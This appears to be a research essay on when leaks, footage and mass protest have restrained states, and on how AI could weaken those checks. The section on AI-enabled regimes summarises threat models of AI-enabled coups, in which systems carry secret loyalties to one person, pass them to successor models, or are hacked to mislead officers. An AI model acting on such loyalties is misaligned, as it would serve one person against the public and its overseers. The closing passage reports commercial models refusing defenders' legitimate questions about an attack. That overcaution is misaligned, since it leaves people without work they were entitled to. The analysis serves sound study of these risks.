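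The war makes later repression harder to interpret, because the government could now treat critics as agents of an enemy. Its officers accused Zahra of working with Iran's enemies. But the mass arrests and most of the prosecutions on record by mid-February began in January, before the bombing. A longer companion paper by the UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran (2026) covers investigations up to 18 February, so its evidence about the January killings also predates the war.

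The length of the blackout is less certain. The mission's second report says it lasted nearly five months from 8 January, the longest nationwide shutdown on record. Its first report says the government shut down the internet on 28 February, which suggests at least some service had returned by then. After that date the government had a wartime reason to keep people offline, so it is impossible to say how much of the five months was meant to stop protest footage.

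The second report also found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in Iran, according to Global Issues. That finding concerned the conduct of the war and doesn't weaken the finding that many of the Iranian government's abuses in January amounted to crimes against humanity.

The UN Human Rights Council responded most clearly to the evidence from January. It held a special session on 23 January, a week after Human Rights Watch called for one, and extended the investigators' mandate by two years. The investigators can't arrest anyone, but they can preserve videos for a future trial. Amnesty International also wanted the Security Council to refer Iran to the International Criminal Court, but Russia and China can veto a referral.

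Without the footage, the world would still have learned about the killings from relatives, doctors and people who left the country, but probably more slowly and with less certainty. After the 2019 protests, Iranian officials took about six months to give even a rough death toll. In 2026 they admitted to 2,000 deaths within a week of the blackout, a few days after the first videos from Kahrizak appeared. The videos probably made the government admit the deaths sooner, although there were also many more deaths than in 2019, which made them harder to hide.

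## What the cases share, where they differ and how typical they are

Fujimori lost Peru's presidency within ten weeks of the broadcast of one videotape, while Iran's rulers stayed in power after video showed hundreds of bodies. The table below compares these two cases with ten others. Times in the last column run from the first publication or broadcast, or from the first protests in the two cases where protesters weren't revealing a secret.

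| Case | Tool | State's advantage | Amplifier | Who acted | Result | Time to constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet *Chronicle*, 1968–83 | Typewriter, carbon paper | Secret police, censorship | Radio Liberty, Amnesty | Few people with power | Perhaps some prisoners protected | None clear |
| Pentagon Papers, 1971 | Photocopier | Secrecy, prosecutors | Newspapers | Supreme Court | Newspapers free to publish | 17 days |
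| FBI files, 1971 | Burglary, photocopier | Agents, informers | *Washington Post*, NBC | FBI director, Congress | End of COINTELPRO, later a wiretap law | 5 weeks; 7½ years for the law |
| Iran, 1978–79 | Cassettes | Army, SAVAK, broadcasting | Mosques, BBC Persian | Strikers, soldiers | Fall of the monarchy | About a year |
| Leipzig, 1989 | Video camera | Stasi, armed police | West German television | Marchers, local officials | Police let the march pass | Before the broadcast |
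| East Timor, 1991 | Video camera | Occupying army | Foreign television | US Congress, later other governments | Training grant cut, later an independence vote | 11 months; nearly 8 years for the vote |
| Peru, 2000 | Stolen videotape | Wiretaps, bribed television | Channel N, then larger channels | President's allies, Congress | President removed | 10 weeks |
| Burma, 2007 | Video camera, internet cafés | Army, internet control | DVB, foreign television | Japan | Small aid grant cancelled | Weeks |
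| NSA files, 2013 | Web crawler | Global interception | *Guardian* and others | Courts, Congress, companies | End of bulk phone records | About 2½ years |
| Xinjiang files, 2019 and 2022 | Leaked and hacked files | Mass data, police | Foreign newsrooms | Western governments | Sanctions, import ban | 8 months for sanctions |
| Blank-paper protests, 2022 | Paper, phones | Phone tracking, censorship | Li Ying's Twitter account | Chinese officials | End of lockdowns, partly for other reasons | 11 days |
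| Iran, 2026 | Phones, satellite dishes | Armed forces, internet shutdown | Persian-language television abroad | UN Human Rights Council | Longer inquiry, killings not stopped | None so far |

### What the weak side borrowed

None of these dissenters matched the state in force or surveillance. In two cases, other people with weapons later shifted the balance of force. Air force technicians and armed civilians fought the Shah's guard in February 1979, and foreign troops entered East Timor in September 1999.

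Reaching the public was easier. West German television and the big American newspapers could roughly match the state's reach. Channel N was tiny, but Peru's larger channels soon showed the same tape. Some dissenters also had help with analysis from Radio Liberty's staff, Senate investigators or forensic experts abroad.

People can restrain a state without matching its reach themselves, but they often need a coalition partner who does match it. Leipzig is the clearest exception, because the police gave way to a huge crowd before any broadcaster showed the march.

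A large foreign audience isn't enough without leverage, and foreign governments had much more of it over Indonesia than over China.

### Which differences go with success

Seven of the twelve cases led to a substantial check on the state: the three American leaks, Leipzig, East Timor, Peru and Iran in 1979. In each, the ruler's own people stopped cooperating, independent courts and newspapers could act, or foreign governments had leverage and eventually used it. The other five cases had little or none of this, and of those five, only the blank-paper protests were followed by a major change of policy.

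This pattern is suggestive, but twelve cases can't establish it. Explaining a movement's success by defections is also partly circular, because soldiers abandoning a ruler is almost the same thing as success.

Larger studies also find that defection matters. Holmberg (2023), in *The decline in success of nonviolent conflicts*, cites an estimate by the political scientists Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth that defection by security forces makes a campaign 46 times as likely to succeed. The figure presumably refers to odds, since a campaign with a 10% chance of success can't become 46 times as likely to succeed. Multiplying its odds of 1 to 9 by 46 would raise its chance to about 84%. But some of this relationship probably exists because soldiers also desert when they think the ruler is about to lose.

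Courts and legislatures seem to need outside pressure. Cebul (2025), in *Nonviolent Action Against Democratic Erosion*, notes that mass protests pushed a reluctant South Korean parliament to impeach one president in 2016 and another in 2024. Truthdig's *Global Lessons on Rebuilding American Democracy* cites research on dictatorships and weakening democracies since the Cold War. Opponents who relied only on lawsuits, legislation and voting had about a 7.5% chance of stopping a slide away from democracy. The chance was about 53% when there was also broad civil resistance.

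Some of that gap may exist because large movements form where the ruler is already weak. Persuasion's *Protests Are Not Emotional Support Groups* (2026) makes this argument about Georgia, whose president Eduard Shevardnadze couldn't pay his police when protesters tried to oust him. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth (2020) responds to such arguments by saying that observers tend to discover a regime's weakness only after it has fallen. Chenoweth also argues that nonviolent campaigns still do better than armed ones after accounting for the type of regime, its repression and its military strength. That comparison doesn't show that either kind of campaign would succeed against a ruler whose police are well paid and loyal.

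Chenoweth also thinks that mass participation and defections have historically mattered much more than the behaviour of "fickle foreign governments". East Timor seems to be a counterexample, but foreign pressure may help people under occupation more than those who want their own rulers to give up power.

The time lags depend largely on who has to act. The FBI's director could end a programme with an order, and a court facing an emergency request could rule within days. Legislation took years, and so did foreign pressure on Indonesia. Long lags also weaken the evidence that dissent or exposure caused the outcome, because other events in between may have contributed. The Times's return to publishing after 17 days can be explained without such events, but East Timor's independence is hard to explain without a financial crisis.

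Several cases fit the pattern badly. In China in 2022, the government changed course without any visible defection or foreign pressure. The NSA case had independent courts, a free press and cooperative companies, yet surveillance under Section 702 grew nearly fourfold. Ellsberg won in court but didn't achieve his aim in leaking the papers. Iran's 1979 revolution was the most complete victory of these cases, but it brought to power the government that shot protesters in 2026.

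### Why famous cases mislead

People learn about exposures mainly from the ones that became famous, which can badly distort their estimate of how often exposure works. Suppose dissidents expose 100 abuses and 10 of these exposures lead to a check, so the true success rate is 10%. Historians and journalists remember 9 of the 10 successes but only 6 of the 90 failures. Someone who studies the 15 remembered cases will conclude that exposure works 60% of the time.

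The size of the distortion depends on how much more memorable successes are:

remembered odds = true odds × (share of successes remembered ÷ share of failures remembered)

Here the true odds of success are 1 to 9. People remember 90% of the successes and about 6.7% of the failures, so a success is 13.5 times as likely to be remembered. The remembered odds are therefore 13.5 to 9, or 3 to 2, so 60% of the remembered cases are successes.

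Selection can also make causes harder to identify. All twelve cases in the table had an amplifier of some kind, but this doesn't show that amplifiers are necessary, because a film that no broadcaster showed would probably be missing from the table whether or not it had worked.

Comparisons within a single case avoid part of this difficulty. The comparisons of filmed and unfilmed killings in Dili and of East German areas with and without Western television both include people or places that a list of famous films would leave out.

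Chenoweth began collecting data because of a similar doubt. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) describes a 2006 workshop where the readings used cases such as Serbia, the Philippines and Poland to argue for civil resistance. Chenoweth kept thinking of failures, including Tiananmen Square, Hungary in 1956 and Burma in 1988, and suspected that the successes were outliers. Stephan, another attendee, challenged Chenoweth to design a study that would settle the question.

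The list is meant to include every campaign since 1900 that had at least 1,000 participants and aimed to overthrow a government or win a territory's independence, whether or not it succeeded. It is far more complete than a set of famous cases, but it leaves out movements that police broke up before they grew that large.

### How often mass campaigns succeed

Chenoweth's 2020 article covers 628 campaigns between 1900 and 2019, of which 325 were mainly nonviolent. A campaign counts as a success if it brings down the government or wins independence within a year of its peak. Among the campaigns that had ended, about 51% of the nonviolent ones succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Another 16% of the nonviolent campaigns had limited success.

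The success rate of nonviolent campaigns reached 65% in the 1990s but has been under 34% since 2010. The rate for violent campaigns since 2010 is only 8%. The decline in nonviolent success doesn't seem to depend on one version of the campaign list. An earlier count by Chenoweth, reported in Sojourners' *Why Today's Protests Are Easier to Start…and Less Successful*, gave around 70% for the 1990s and 30% for 2010 to 2017. *Updating nonviolent campaigns* (Chenoweth and Shay, 2022) dated the start of the decline to 2001, using 389 campaigns from 1945 to 2013.

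Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab, which Chenoweth directs, gives a much bleaker figure, saying that "mass movements demanding democracy" have been defeated in about 90% of cases since 2010. The lab doesn't explain how it got this number, so any attempt to reconcile the two figures relies on inference.

Partial successes can't account for the difference. Even if every campaign that fell short of full success counted as a defeat, a 34% success rate would mean only 66% were defeated. Later failures are unlikely to account for it either. If 60 nonviolent campaigns ended in the 2010s and 20 of them succeeded, another 140 would have had to fail, with no successes, to bring the success rate down to 10%. Only 96 began in that decade, which was a record. In 2025 Harvard Magazine still gave the rate as below 34%.

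The lab probably measures success differently from Chenoweth, whose main figure counts the fall of a government as a success whatever replaces it, and includes campaigns for independence. A movement demanding democracy can bring down a ruler and still fail to get it, as happened in Egypt, where President Hosni Mubarak fell in 2011 and the army took power two years later. If, for example, 33 movements out of 100 removed a ruler but a new autocrat took over after 23 of them, the success rate would be 33% by Chenoweth's measure and 10% by one that excluded those 23.

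Neither figure measures the odds that a leak or a video will work. The *Chronicle*'s editors, Ellsberg and Snowden weren't running campaigns to overthrow anyone, so the data would not include them. The figures are more relevant to cases like Leipzig and Iran, where the outcome depended on crowds.

A success rate also needs a comparison, because some rulers would have fallen without any protest. Dahl, Gleditsch and colleagues (2026) tried to provide one in *Only a Moment in Time* by comparing undemocratic countries that had recent mass campaigns for democracy with those that didn't, for every year from 1900 to 2019. They counted a country as becoming democratic when its score on an expert-rated index of electoral democracy, which runs from 0 to 1, rose above 0.4. They looked for this change during a campaign and in the two years after it, because elections take time to organise.

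In simplified form, their model is:

log-odds of becoming a democracy = baseline + θ × campaign + other factors

"Campaign" is 1 if a country has a campaign or had one in the previous two years, and 0 otherwise. The other factors are income, population and the length of time under autocracy. Dahl and colleagues let θ, the effect of a campaign, change from year to year, whereas earlier researchers assumed it was the same throughout the century.

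The researchers found that mobilisation clearly helped countries become democratic only from the early 1980s to about 2014, with the strongest effect just before 2000. For most of the century before that, campaigns helped to remove leaders but had no detectable effect on democracy. After about 2010, campaigns no longer had a detectable effect on removing leaders. To test whether a few cases explained this recent decline, the researchers recoded some failures after 2010 as successes. They had to recode about ten before the decline became much smaller.

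Individual recent campaigns can still have worked despite the finding of "no detectable effect." The data end in 2019, and several rulers have lost since then. *Mass protests that led to regime change had their heyday*, an article by two of the researchers on kolaking's blog, cites Bangladesh, where student protests drove out Sheikh Hasina, and Serbia, where nearly two years of protests ended in an election defeat for Aleksandar Vučić's side. The two researchers say they can't tell whether the pattern has begun to reverse. *Why Gen-Z Is Rising* (Chenoweth and Cebul, 2026) finds that recent youth-led movements can be powerful but rarely resolve the underlying grievances quickly.

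### Why success has become rarer

In 2020 Chenoweth attributed the falling success rate of nonviolent campaigns mainly to changes in the movements. At their peak, campaigns in the 1990s involved an average of 2.7% of the population, but those since 2010 have involved only 1.3%. Organisers relied more on social media and street protests and less on strikes, which do more damage to a government. More than half of nonviolent campaigns in the 2010s also had a violent fringe, up from about a third before.

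Dahl and colleagues found that changes in the movements' characteristics didn't match the rise and fall in their effectiveness. They suspect a combination of causes, including rulers' incentives and a less favourable international climate. Their measures are crude, and they can't properly test Chenoweth's argument about organisation and social media with their data.

Chenoweth has since put more weight on what governments do. In Tech Policy Press' *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements*, Chenoweth points out that armed movements are also failing more often, which suggests that opponents have become better at defeating both armed and unarmed movements. Harvard Magazine reports that defections, especially by security forces, are declining. Governments purge officers of uncertain loyalty, train soldiers not to sympathize with crowds, and sometimes bring in foreign troops, as Bahrain did with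 Saudi forces.

This explanation fits the cases in the table better than the one about movements does. The Iranian protesters of 2026 faced a force that the government had built to prevent a repeat of 1979, and larger crowds might not have divided it. Facial recognition may also have helped some governments, though the estimates from China concern local unrest, which is much smaller than an uprising.

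### Does naming and shaming work?

Public criticism is the only immediate penalty for most of the abuses that are exposed. The political scientist Emilie Hafner-Burton tested the effects of such criticism in *Sticks and Stones* (2008), using data on 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. She recorded criticism by Amnesty International, Western news magazines and the UN's human rights commission, and looked at how governments behaved afterwards.

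Governments often improved political rights after criticism, for example by holding elections, but they rarely reduced killings, torture and disappearances, which sometimes increased. Hafner-Burton suggests two reasons. A president can call an election more easily than he can control every police station. He may also use violence to cancel out a concession, for example by allowing an election but having his opponents beaten beforehand.

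Critics concentrate on governments that are already getting worse, so a rise in killing after criticism doesn't prove that the criticism caused it. Matthew Krain's *J'accuse!* (2012) looked only at genocides and mass political killings already under way, and found more hopefully that naming and shaming tended to make them less severe. Both results can be right, since a government carrying out mass murder may have more to lose from attention than one that tortures a few prisoners a month.

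Several of the cases resemble Hafner-Burton's pattern. Burma's generals held an election after 2007 under rules they had written. China closed some camps, but many of the people it had detained stayed in prison. In East Timor, killings continued for years after the world saw Stahl's film.

Criticism may also have lost force since Hafner-Burton's data ended. The Ash Center's *Countering Autocratization*, a report on a 2025 summit of activists, scholars and donors from 21 countries, says that shaming and sanctions are weaker than in the past. Cebul makes a similar point about fading Western support for democracy. These are informed judgements, and nobody seems to have repeated Hafner-Burton's full comparison with data from the 2020s.

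### What happens when governments cut the internet

Burma in 2007 and Iran in 2026 both shut down the internet while security forces were attacking protesters. Anita Gohdes's *Pulling the Plug* (2015) compares the timing of network outages in Syria's civil war from 2011 to 2013 with the number of people government forces killed.

A shutdown can stop people from reporting deaths, so counting reports might make killing appear to fall. Gohdes therefore used four separate lists of victims and estimated from their overlap how many deaths none of them had recorded. In an invented example with two lists, one has 100 names, the other has 80 and they share 40, so the second list includes 40% of the people on the first. If it also includes 40% of all victims, there were 200 victims in total. The lists contain 140 different people, so about 60 are missing from both. The estimate will be wrong if the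 same well-known deaths tend to appear on every list, but having four lists makes this easier to detect and correct.

Gohdes found that government forces killed significantly more people during outages. She argues that the government cut communications as part of its military offensives, to make it harder for opponents to coordinate. On that reading, the outages made the offensives more effective but didn't cause them. Her finding is stronger evidence than an internet researcher's remark that Iran's worst killings have come during blackouts, because she measured outages and killings over time and allowed for unrecorded deaths.

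Internet shutdowns have a drawback for the government too. In *Repression Technology* (2020), Gohdes used a computer program to sort reports of killings in Syria into targeted and indiscriminate ones. Areas with better internet access had more targeted killings, while areas with limited access had more indiscriminate violence. She argues that officials who can monitor messages know whom to look for, and lose that information when they cut the connection. An open network can therefore help protesters send out video but also help the police find the protesters.

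In Syria's war, the government was fighting armed groups as well as killing civilians. A government facing unarmed protesters might cut the internet mainly to keep crowds from growing or to hide what its forces are doing. Gohdes's results make it reasonable to treat a sudden nationwide shutdown as a warning of violence, but they can't show how many people would have survived if the network had stayed on.

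## Which of these checks an AI-enabled regime would weaken

Mass campaigns were already failing more often in the 2010s, when AI could do little for most governments. More capable AI could make success rarer still, but it threatens some checks on the state much more than others. Police can already use AI to identify people in a crowd by their faces, but no ruler yet has enough machines to replace soldiers who refuse to shoot. A ruler who did would no longer need most of the people whose refusal to cooperate brought down the Shah of Iran.

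### Soldiers, officials and strikers

In the lecture that Tech Policy Press published, Chenoweth recounted how Serbian police were ordered to fire on unarmed demonstrators when Slobodan Milošević tried to steal an election in 2000. The police pretended not to hear the order, and activists listening on stolen walkie-talkies realised they had won. If the police had been machines built to obey their commander, they would have carried out the order.

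Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar start from this difference in *AI-Enabled Coups*. They have in mind AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can also control robots. A ruler wouldn't have to win such systems over, and there could be a great many of them. Forethought calculates that if an AI system needed no more computing power than a human brain, a company could afford to run millions or billions of copies by 2030. The paper describes three dangers:

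- Open loyalty. A head of state insists that AI in the army and civil service obey him personally. He then has no need of the officers and clerks who might have refused his orders.
- Secret loyalty. The head of an AI company has its systems build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation of models. Those models do the same to their successors, until an army buys one.
- Exclusive access. A few officials or executives keep the most capable AI to themselves. They use it to outmanoeuvre opponents, hack the army's robots or build their own in secret.

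The same AI could break a strike by doing the strikers' work. Once the ruler had won, it could replace his supporters too, leaving nobody able to bargain with him. This part of the argument depends heavily on robots, since software alone can't do physical work such as running an oil field. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 with mass production. It adds that robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at every task.

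A ruler would become less vulnerable to police refusing orders long before he had automated the whole force. Suppose he has 10,000 police and needs 2,000 of them to clear a square. He fails only if more than 8,000 refuse. If he buys 1,000 armed drones, each of which does the work of one officer, he needs only 1,000 willing officers and fails only if more than 9,000 refuse. With 2,000 drones, a number equal to a fifth of his police, he can clear the square even if every officer refuses.

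AI could also mislead the soldiers who remained, because each officer's choice depends on what he expects the others to do. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most of an army relies on a single AI system for advice. Plotters hack it and use it to tell every officer at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded.

The best reply is that rulers will need people for some time. Forethought itself expects automation to be gradual, and somebody has to install the machines, repair them and decide whose orders they accept. Chenoweth thinks governments now use AI mainly to control information, choose whom to punish and divide their opponents. To keep their forces loyal, they still use older methods, such as paying off the inner circle and splitting up the security forces so that a mutiny in one part won't spread.

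Some of the new machines also do less than their appearance suggests. *AI for Individual Rights*, a newsletter from the Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group that trains dissidents to use AI, describes a robot dog that police in Kazakhstan took to public celebrations in 2026. It scanned faces and alerted nearby officers to matches, but an officer still had to walk over and deal with each person it flagged. Over two days, with more than 115,000 people attending, it flagged four people, none of them accused of anything worse than unpaid debts.

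Gradual automation offers less protection against a coup than against ordinary repression. Forethought points out that a few battalions have sometimes seized power when other forces did not intervene, so a small automated force might also be enough. But holding a country through months of strikes takes far more people than seizing a capital, and the new ruler might still need most of those people.

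Forethought also recommends training AI to follow the law, so that it refuses to take part in a coup. It would prevent any one person from directing enough military AI to seize power, and have armies use several developers so that a hidden loyalty in one developer's AI can't spread throughout the forces. If all this worked, AI could be a firmer check than conscripts, because a regime couldn't bribe it or threaten its family.

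However, the law is often least clear in a constitutional crisis, when it matters most. A president and a court may disagree about what is legal, and a leader could use AI to write a very persuasive justification for his orders. The proposal also does little for people who already live under a dictatorship, where the ruler makes the law. Iran made it a crime in 2025 to share images with foreign media, so a law-abiding AI policeman there would arrest the person filming. Forethought recognises this limit and writes its recommendations for democracies.

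### Leaks

Ellsberg, Snowden and Montesinos's bookkeeper could leak files because their employers needed people to handle those files. If AI did that work, fewer people would see anything worth leaking. Forethought gives the example of a secret weapons programme, which today needs many workers over a long period, and any of them might talk.

Suppose that in any year one insider in 10,000 is willing to leak, and that each decides independently. The chance of at least one leak from *n* insiders is then:

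chance of a leak = 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

If each insider independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking in a given year, an agency with 10,000 insiders has about a 63% chance of a leak that year. If AI lets the agency manage with 100, the chance falls to about 1%. The agency could also watch 100 people much more closely than 10,000, and software could compare each person's searches and downloads with their normal work.

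Larger archives would partly offset the loss of insiders who could leak files. A surveillance system works best when everyone's records are searchable in one place, but this also makes them easier to steal together. If an agency goes from 10,000 insiders to 100, and each can reach 100 times as many files, it will lose about as many files in the long run, but in rare, huge batches. Rare leaks are more useful to historians than to prisoners, who need help soon. Hackers can also steal files without an insider, as they did with the Xinjiang Police Files.

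Security services that work on AI can still leak. The Human Rights Foundation describes leaked documents, reported by the Russian investigative outlet IStories, about PAUK ("spider"), a system that Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) had planned. Officers would have used a chatbot to search news sites and Telegram channels together with internal files, phone numbers and licence plates. The project ended without a working system. One leak about an unfinished project can't show whether leaks are becoming rarer, and an agency that had automated more of its work would have had fewer people who could leak.

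### What people dare to say

Protest can spread only if people reveal what they think, and AI makes it easier to find those who do. The Stasi had files on the Leipzig activists but not on most of the crowd. Software that could read every message would let a police force watch everyone.

Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest (2025), in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*, model how people respond. Each person has a level of desired dissent, δ, between 0 and 1, which is how strongly she would express herself if it were safe. She also has a level of boldness, β, which measures how much she minds holding back. The authority, which could be a government, an employer or a social media company, chooses three things:

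- tolerance, τ, the strongest dissent it leaves unpunished
- severity, ψ, how harshly it punishes
- surveillance, ν, between 0 and 1, how hard it looks.

If someone expresses dissent of strength *a*, the authority notices with this probability:

chance of being noticed = ν + (1 − ν) × *a*

Even with no surveillance, then, loud dissent attracts attention, and when ν is 1 the authority notices everything. Each person chooses *a*, up to her desired level, to get the highest payoff:

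payoff = β × (1 − δ + *a*) − expected punishment

Punishment can be uniform or proportional. Uniform punishment has the same severity, ψ, for anything above the limit τ, like cutting off someone's internet access whatever she posted. Proportional punishment has severity ψ × (*a* − τ), so it rises with the offence, like a speeding fine.

An invented example shows why the form matters. Three people all have a boldness of 2, and the authority tolerates dissent up to 0.2. Uniform punishment has a severity of 1 and proportional punishment a severity of 2.5. Take the person who wants to express 0.55. Saying all of it, instead of stopping at the limit, is worth 2 × (0.55 − 0.2) = 0.7 to her. With uniform punishment and no surveillance, her expected punishment is 0.55, so she speaks. If surveillance rises to 0.5, the authority notices her with probability 0.775. Her expected punishment is now greater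 than 0.7, so she stops at 0.2. The same calculation for all three people gives these results:

| Punishment | Surveillance | Wants 0.3, says | Wants 0.55, says | Wants 0.9, says |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.9 |
| Uniform | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Uniform | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Proportional | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Proportional | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Proportional | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

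Uniform punishment silences moderate critics but not radicals, who would face the same penalty for saying less. Under proportional punishment, radicals tone down their criticism and mild critics carry on, but once surveillance is complete, everyone says no more than the state tolerates.

An AI-enabled regime could greatly weaken protest cascades as a check. In Lohmann's account of Leipzig, people learned most when moderates joined the protests. A state that combines uniform punishment with good surveillance might therefore leave a few radicals at large without much risk, since people can't learn from them what their neighbours think.

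Daymude and colleagues also show that the results hold when people can only estimate how closely the authority is watching. A government can therefore get the same silence from people who wrongly believe it reads everything, which is the effect the FBI wanted from its "agent behind every mailbox". The researchers cite a study of Wikipedia traffic after the first Snowden articles in June 2013. Visits to pages on privacy-sensitive topics fell immediately, although the NSA had already been watching and only public knowledge had changed.

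The authority in the model wants to minimize dissent while avoiding having to punish people. The model assumes surveillance is free, which fits the Stasi poorly, given its 91,000 staff, but AI is making the assumption more realistic. The authority's ideal policy is to tolerate no dissent, see everything and threaten punishments so harsh that it never has to carry them out.

Daymude and colleagues then simulated an authority that had to find this policy by trial and error. In each round it changed one setting slightly and kept the change if its costs fell. In one run with 100,000 people, it first tolerated all dissent, because punishing so many people would have cost too much. Then it gradually lowered the limit on how much dissent it tolerated. Outspoken people kept trimming what they said to stay within the limit, and by round 5,000 almost no dissent was left. Since a round stands for days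 or weeks, that would take more than 13 years.

In the model, dissidents' best reply is widespread defiance at the start, which makes harsher policies too burdensome for the authority to try. When most people in the simulation were bold and had a moderate desire to dissent, the authority almost never found a policy that suppressed them, even after 10,000 rounds. As a real example, the researchers cite Green Dam, Chinese filtering software that met a public backlash in 2009. The government postponed the project, though it later returned in a modified form.

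AI could undermine this reply as well. Early defiance works in the model because punishment takes a lot of resources, and software that automatically froze accounts or blocked train tickets would reduce the resources needed. The main model also leaves out people's influence on one another, so it can't show how protests like those in Leipzig might happen. In early trials that added this influence, a small, bold minority was not enough to set off wider defiance.

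Surveillance hasn't always kept protesters at home. In 2026 police in Delhi sent vans with 360-degree cameras and facial recognition to what the Human Rights Foundation calls India's largest youth protest in decades. Activists have asked two courts to declare the scanning unconstitutional and order the data destroyed. Indian students can still bring such a case, which may be partly why they marched. People who expect no help from a court have more reason to fear the same cameras.

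### Footage that anyone can deny

Iranian officials dismissed some of the January 2026 footage as AI-made. This was an attempt to exploit the liar's dividend, which the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron described in 2019 as the advantage liars gain when the public knows that footage can be faked.

Courts can face objections that digital evidence may be AI-generated or altered, which *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof before the International Criminal Court* (Dashti, 2026) calls "synthetic doubt". The International Criminal Court, which tries people for war crimes and similar offences, already relies on digital evidence. Social media videos were central to its 2017 arrest warrant for the Libyan commander Mahmoud al-Werfalli. The court's judges have not yet had to rule on a claim that a video was a deepfake.

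A defendant can benefit from suggesting that a video might be fake, even if he persuades nobody that it is. He can delay the trial, force the other side to hire experts and reduce the weight that judges give the evidence. Raising the doubt takes almost no effort, but checking the video may require the original file, the phone, the platform's records and a laboratory. A state can get access to these more easily than a local journalist or a victim's lawyer can.

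Judges can't make the accused prove that the video is fake, because the court's statute puts the whole burden of proof on the prosecution. Dashti proposes a three-step procedure. First, whoever offers the video gives basic evidence of where it came from. Anyone who wants it examined more closely must then give a specific reason to suspect this video, and the existence of AI is not reason enough. Finally, the judges order checks in proportion to the doubt. The objector never has to prove the video is fake, so the burden of proof stays on the prosecution.

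Provenance, the documented history of a file from the event to the courtroom, helps with the basic evidence, but technical labels can hide its limits. A hash, a short code calculated from a file, shows that the file hasn't changed since an investigator saved it, but the file may have been fake from the start. C2PA, a standard for recording a file's origin and edits, can't prove that the event happened as shown, and most people filming in a war use ordinary phones without it. Detection software gives only probabilities and can mistake a compressed but authentic video for a fake.

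Evidence of a video's origin can also endanger the person who filmed it. Messaging apps often remove the data showing when and where a video was filmed, which protects that person from the police but makes the video easier to dismiss. Many of the Iranians who filmed in January 2026 had to accept this tradeoff.

Independent evidence, which investigators had for the Kahrizak morgue videos, is therefore a stronger reply. AI may one day make it easy to fake a dozen consistent clips, but it can't alter pictures that a foreign satellite company already holds.

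Outside court, people rarely check evidence so carefully. In *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, Mohamed (2025) studied how people in Sudan's civil war reacted to fakes and to false claims of fakery. In July 2023 the politician Mubarak Ardol said that a leaked recording of him was AI-generated, though investigations found it authentic. Of 105 popular comments on his statement, 91.4% expressed distrust of it and 1.9% expressed belief. Some commenters cited overlapping voices that they thought AI couldn't yet produce, and others cited his reputation.

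Another false claim was much more successful. Early in the war, army supporters said that the rival commander known as Hemedti was dead and that new videos of him were AI-generated. A Sudanese fact-checking organisation surveyed 378 people who had seen a later, genuine video, and found that 52.6% thought it was real, while the rest distrusted it or weren't sure.

In 2024, someone circulated a recording that really was fake, using a clone of the army chief's voice, and most commenters rejected that too. Only about a tenth of the reasons they gave mentioned AI; more often, they attacked the person who had posted it. Mohamed concludes that people mostly judged recordings by their politics. The samples are small, and popular comments may not reflect what most Sudanese thought.

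If this pattern holds elsewhere, a government's denial will do little among people who already hate it and will be most useful with its own side. A soldier who doesn't want to believe that his colleagues shot prisoners needs only a reason to doubt the video, not proof that it is fake, until he is ordered to march.

### Penalties from abroad

Foreign governments could pressure Indonesia in 1999 because it needed their loans. A regime that led the world in AI might need much less from them. Forethought warns that very rapid AI progress could give one country extreme dominance over all the others, so that whoever seized power there might then control the rest of the world. Its warning concerns the United States, and possibly China in future. Money from AI could also make a government less dependent on its taxpayers, as oil has done in some autocracies.

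Speed is a separate problem. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Rose Hadshar said that checks and balances developed over centuries to work at the speed of human decisions. She doubts that they would automatically work against someone with a vast and very fast AI workforce. Foreign penalties are already too slow to stop a massacre like Iran's, which didn't require such advanced technology.

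But most dictatorships are far behind the leaders in AI. They have to get chips, cloud services or complete surveillance systems from someone else, and a supplier can refuse to sell. An AI company can also write limits into a contract that the government can't change by itself. Suppliers have less leverage when they don't mind repression, and many autocracies have bought their facial recognition from China. Open-weight models weaken this leverage further, because nobody can take back a model that a government has already downloaded.

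### What small models can do for dissidents

Those same models are the safest for dissidents to use. In *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders* (2026), Alex Gladstein, chief strategy officer of the Human Rights Foundation, argues that cheap AI may help dissidents more than rulers, because rulers already have investigators, designers and public relations firms, while dissident groups typically have none. He also writes that activists "wouldn't think of challenging today's computerized tyrants with typewriters".

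Gladstein's foundation promotes and teaches these tools, so it has an interest in their success. His argument is convincing for office work such as translating a witness statement or building a website, but less so for the wider contest between dissidents and governments, because a government also gains abilities it never had, such as reading everyone's messages.

Searching a leak is one of the better uses of a small AI model. The Guardian held about 58,000 Snowden files. At two minutes each, a reporter would need nearly a year of full-time work to look at them all. A model running on the newspaper's own computer, at five seconds a file, would finish in under four days. Reporters would still have to read what it found, because small models can mistranslate documents or invent a quotation. The model could also miss relevant files.

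AI can also check more footage than any group of volunteers could watch. Chenoweth describes activists who, without needing cameras of their own, wrote an algorithm to study camera footage from polling stations during Russia's 2018 municipal elections. They trained it to recognize the movements of someone casting a normal vote and flag anything else, which led them to hundreds of instances of ballot stuffing. More recently, Freedom House's China Dissent Monitor has used AI to find and record posts about protests in China before censors delete them.

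Running a model privately matters because a company that hosts one can read a dissident's questions, close her account or hand her data to a government. The Human Rights Foundation says that by May 2026 a small chatbot could run entirely on an iPhone. Larger models need a powerful computer or a rented server. The foundation rents servers with hardware meant to stop the cloud company from reading what activists type.

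Companies may also refuse legitimate work. When attackers used OpenAI's models to break into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, commercial models blocked its staff's questions about the attack because their safeguards couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on their own computers instead. A group that wanted to examine spyware on a member's phone could have the same problem.

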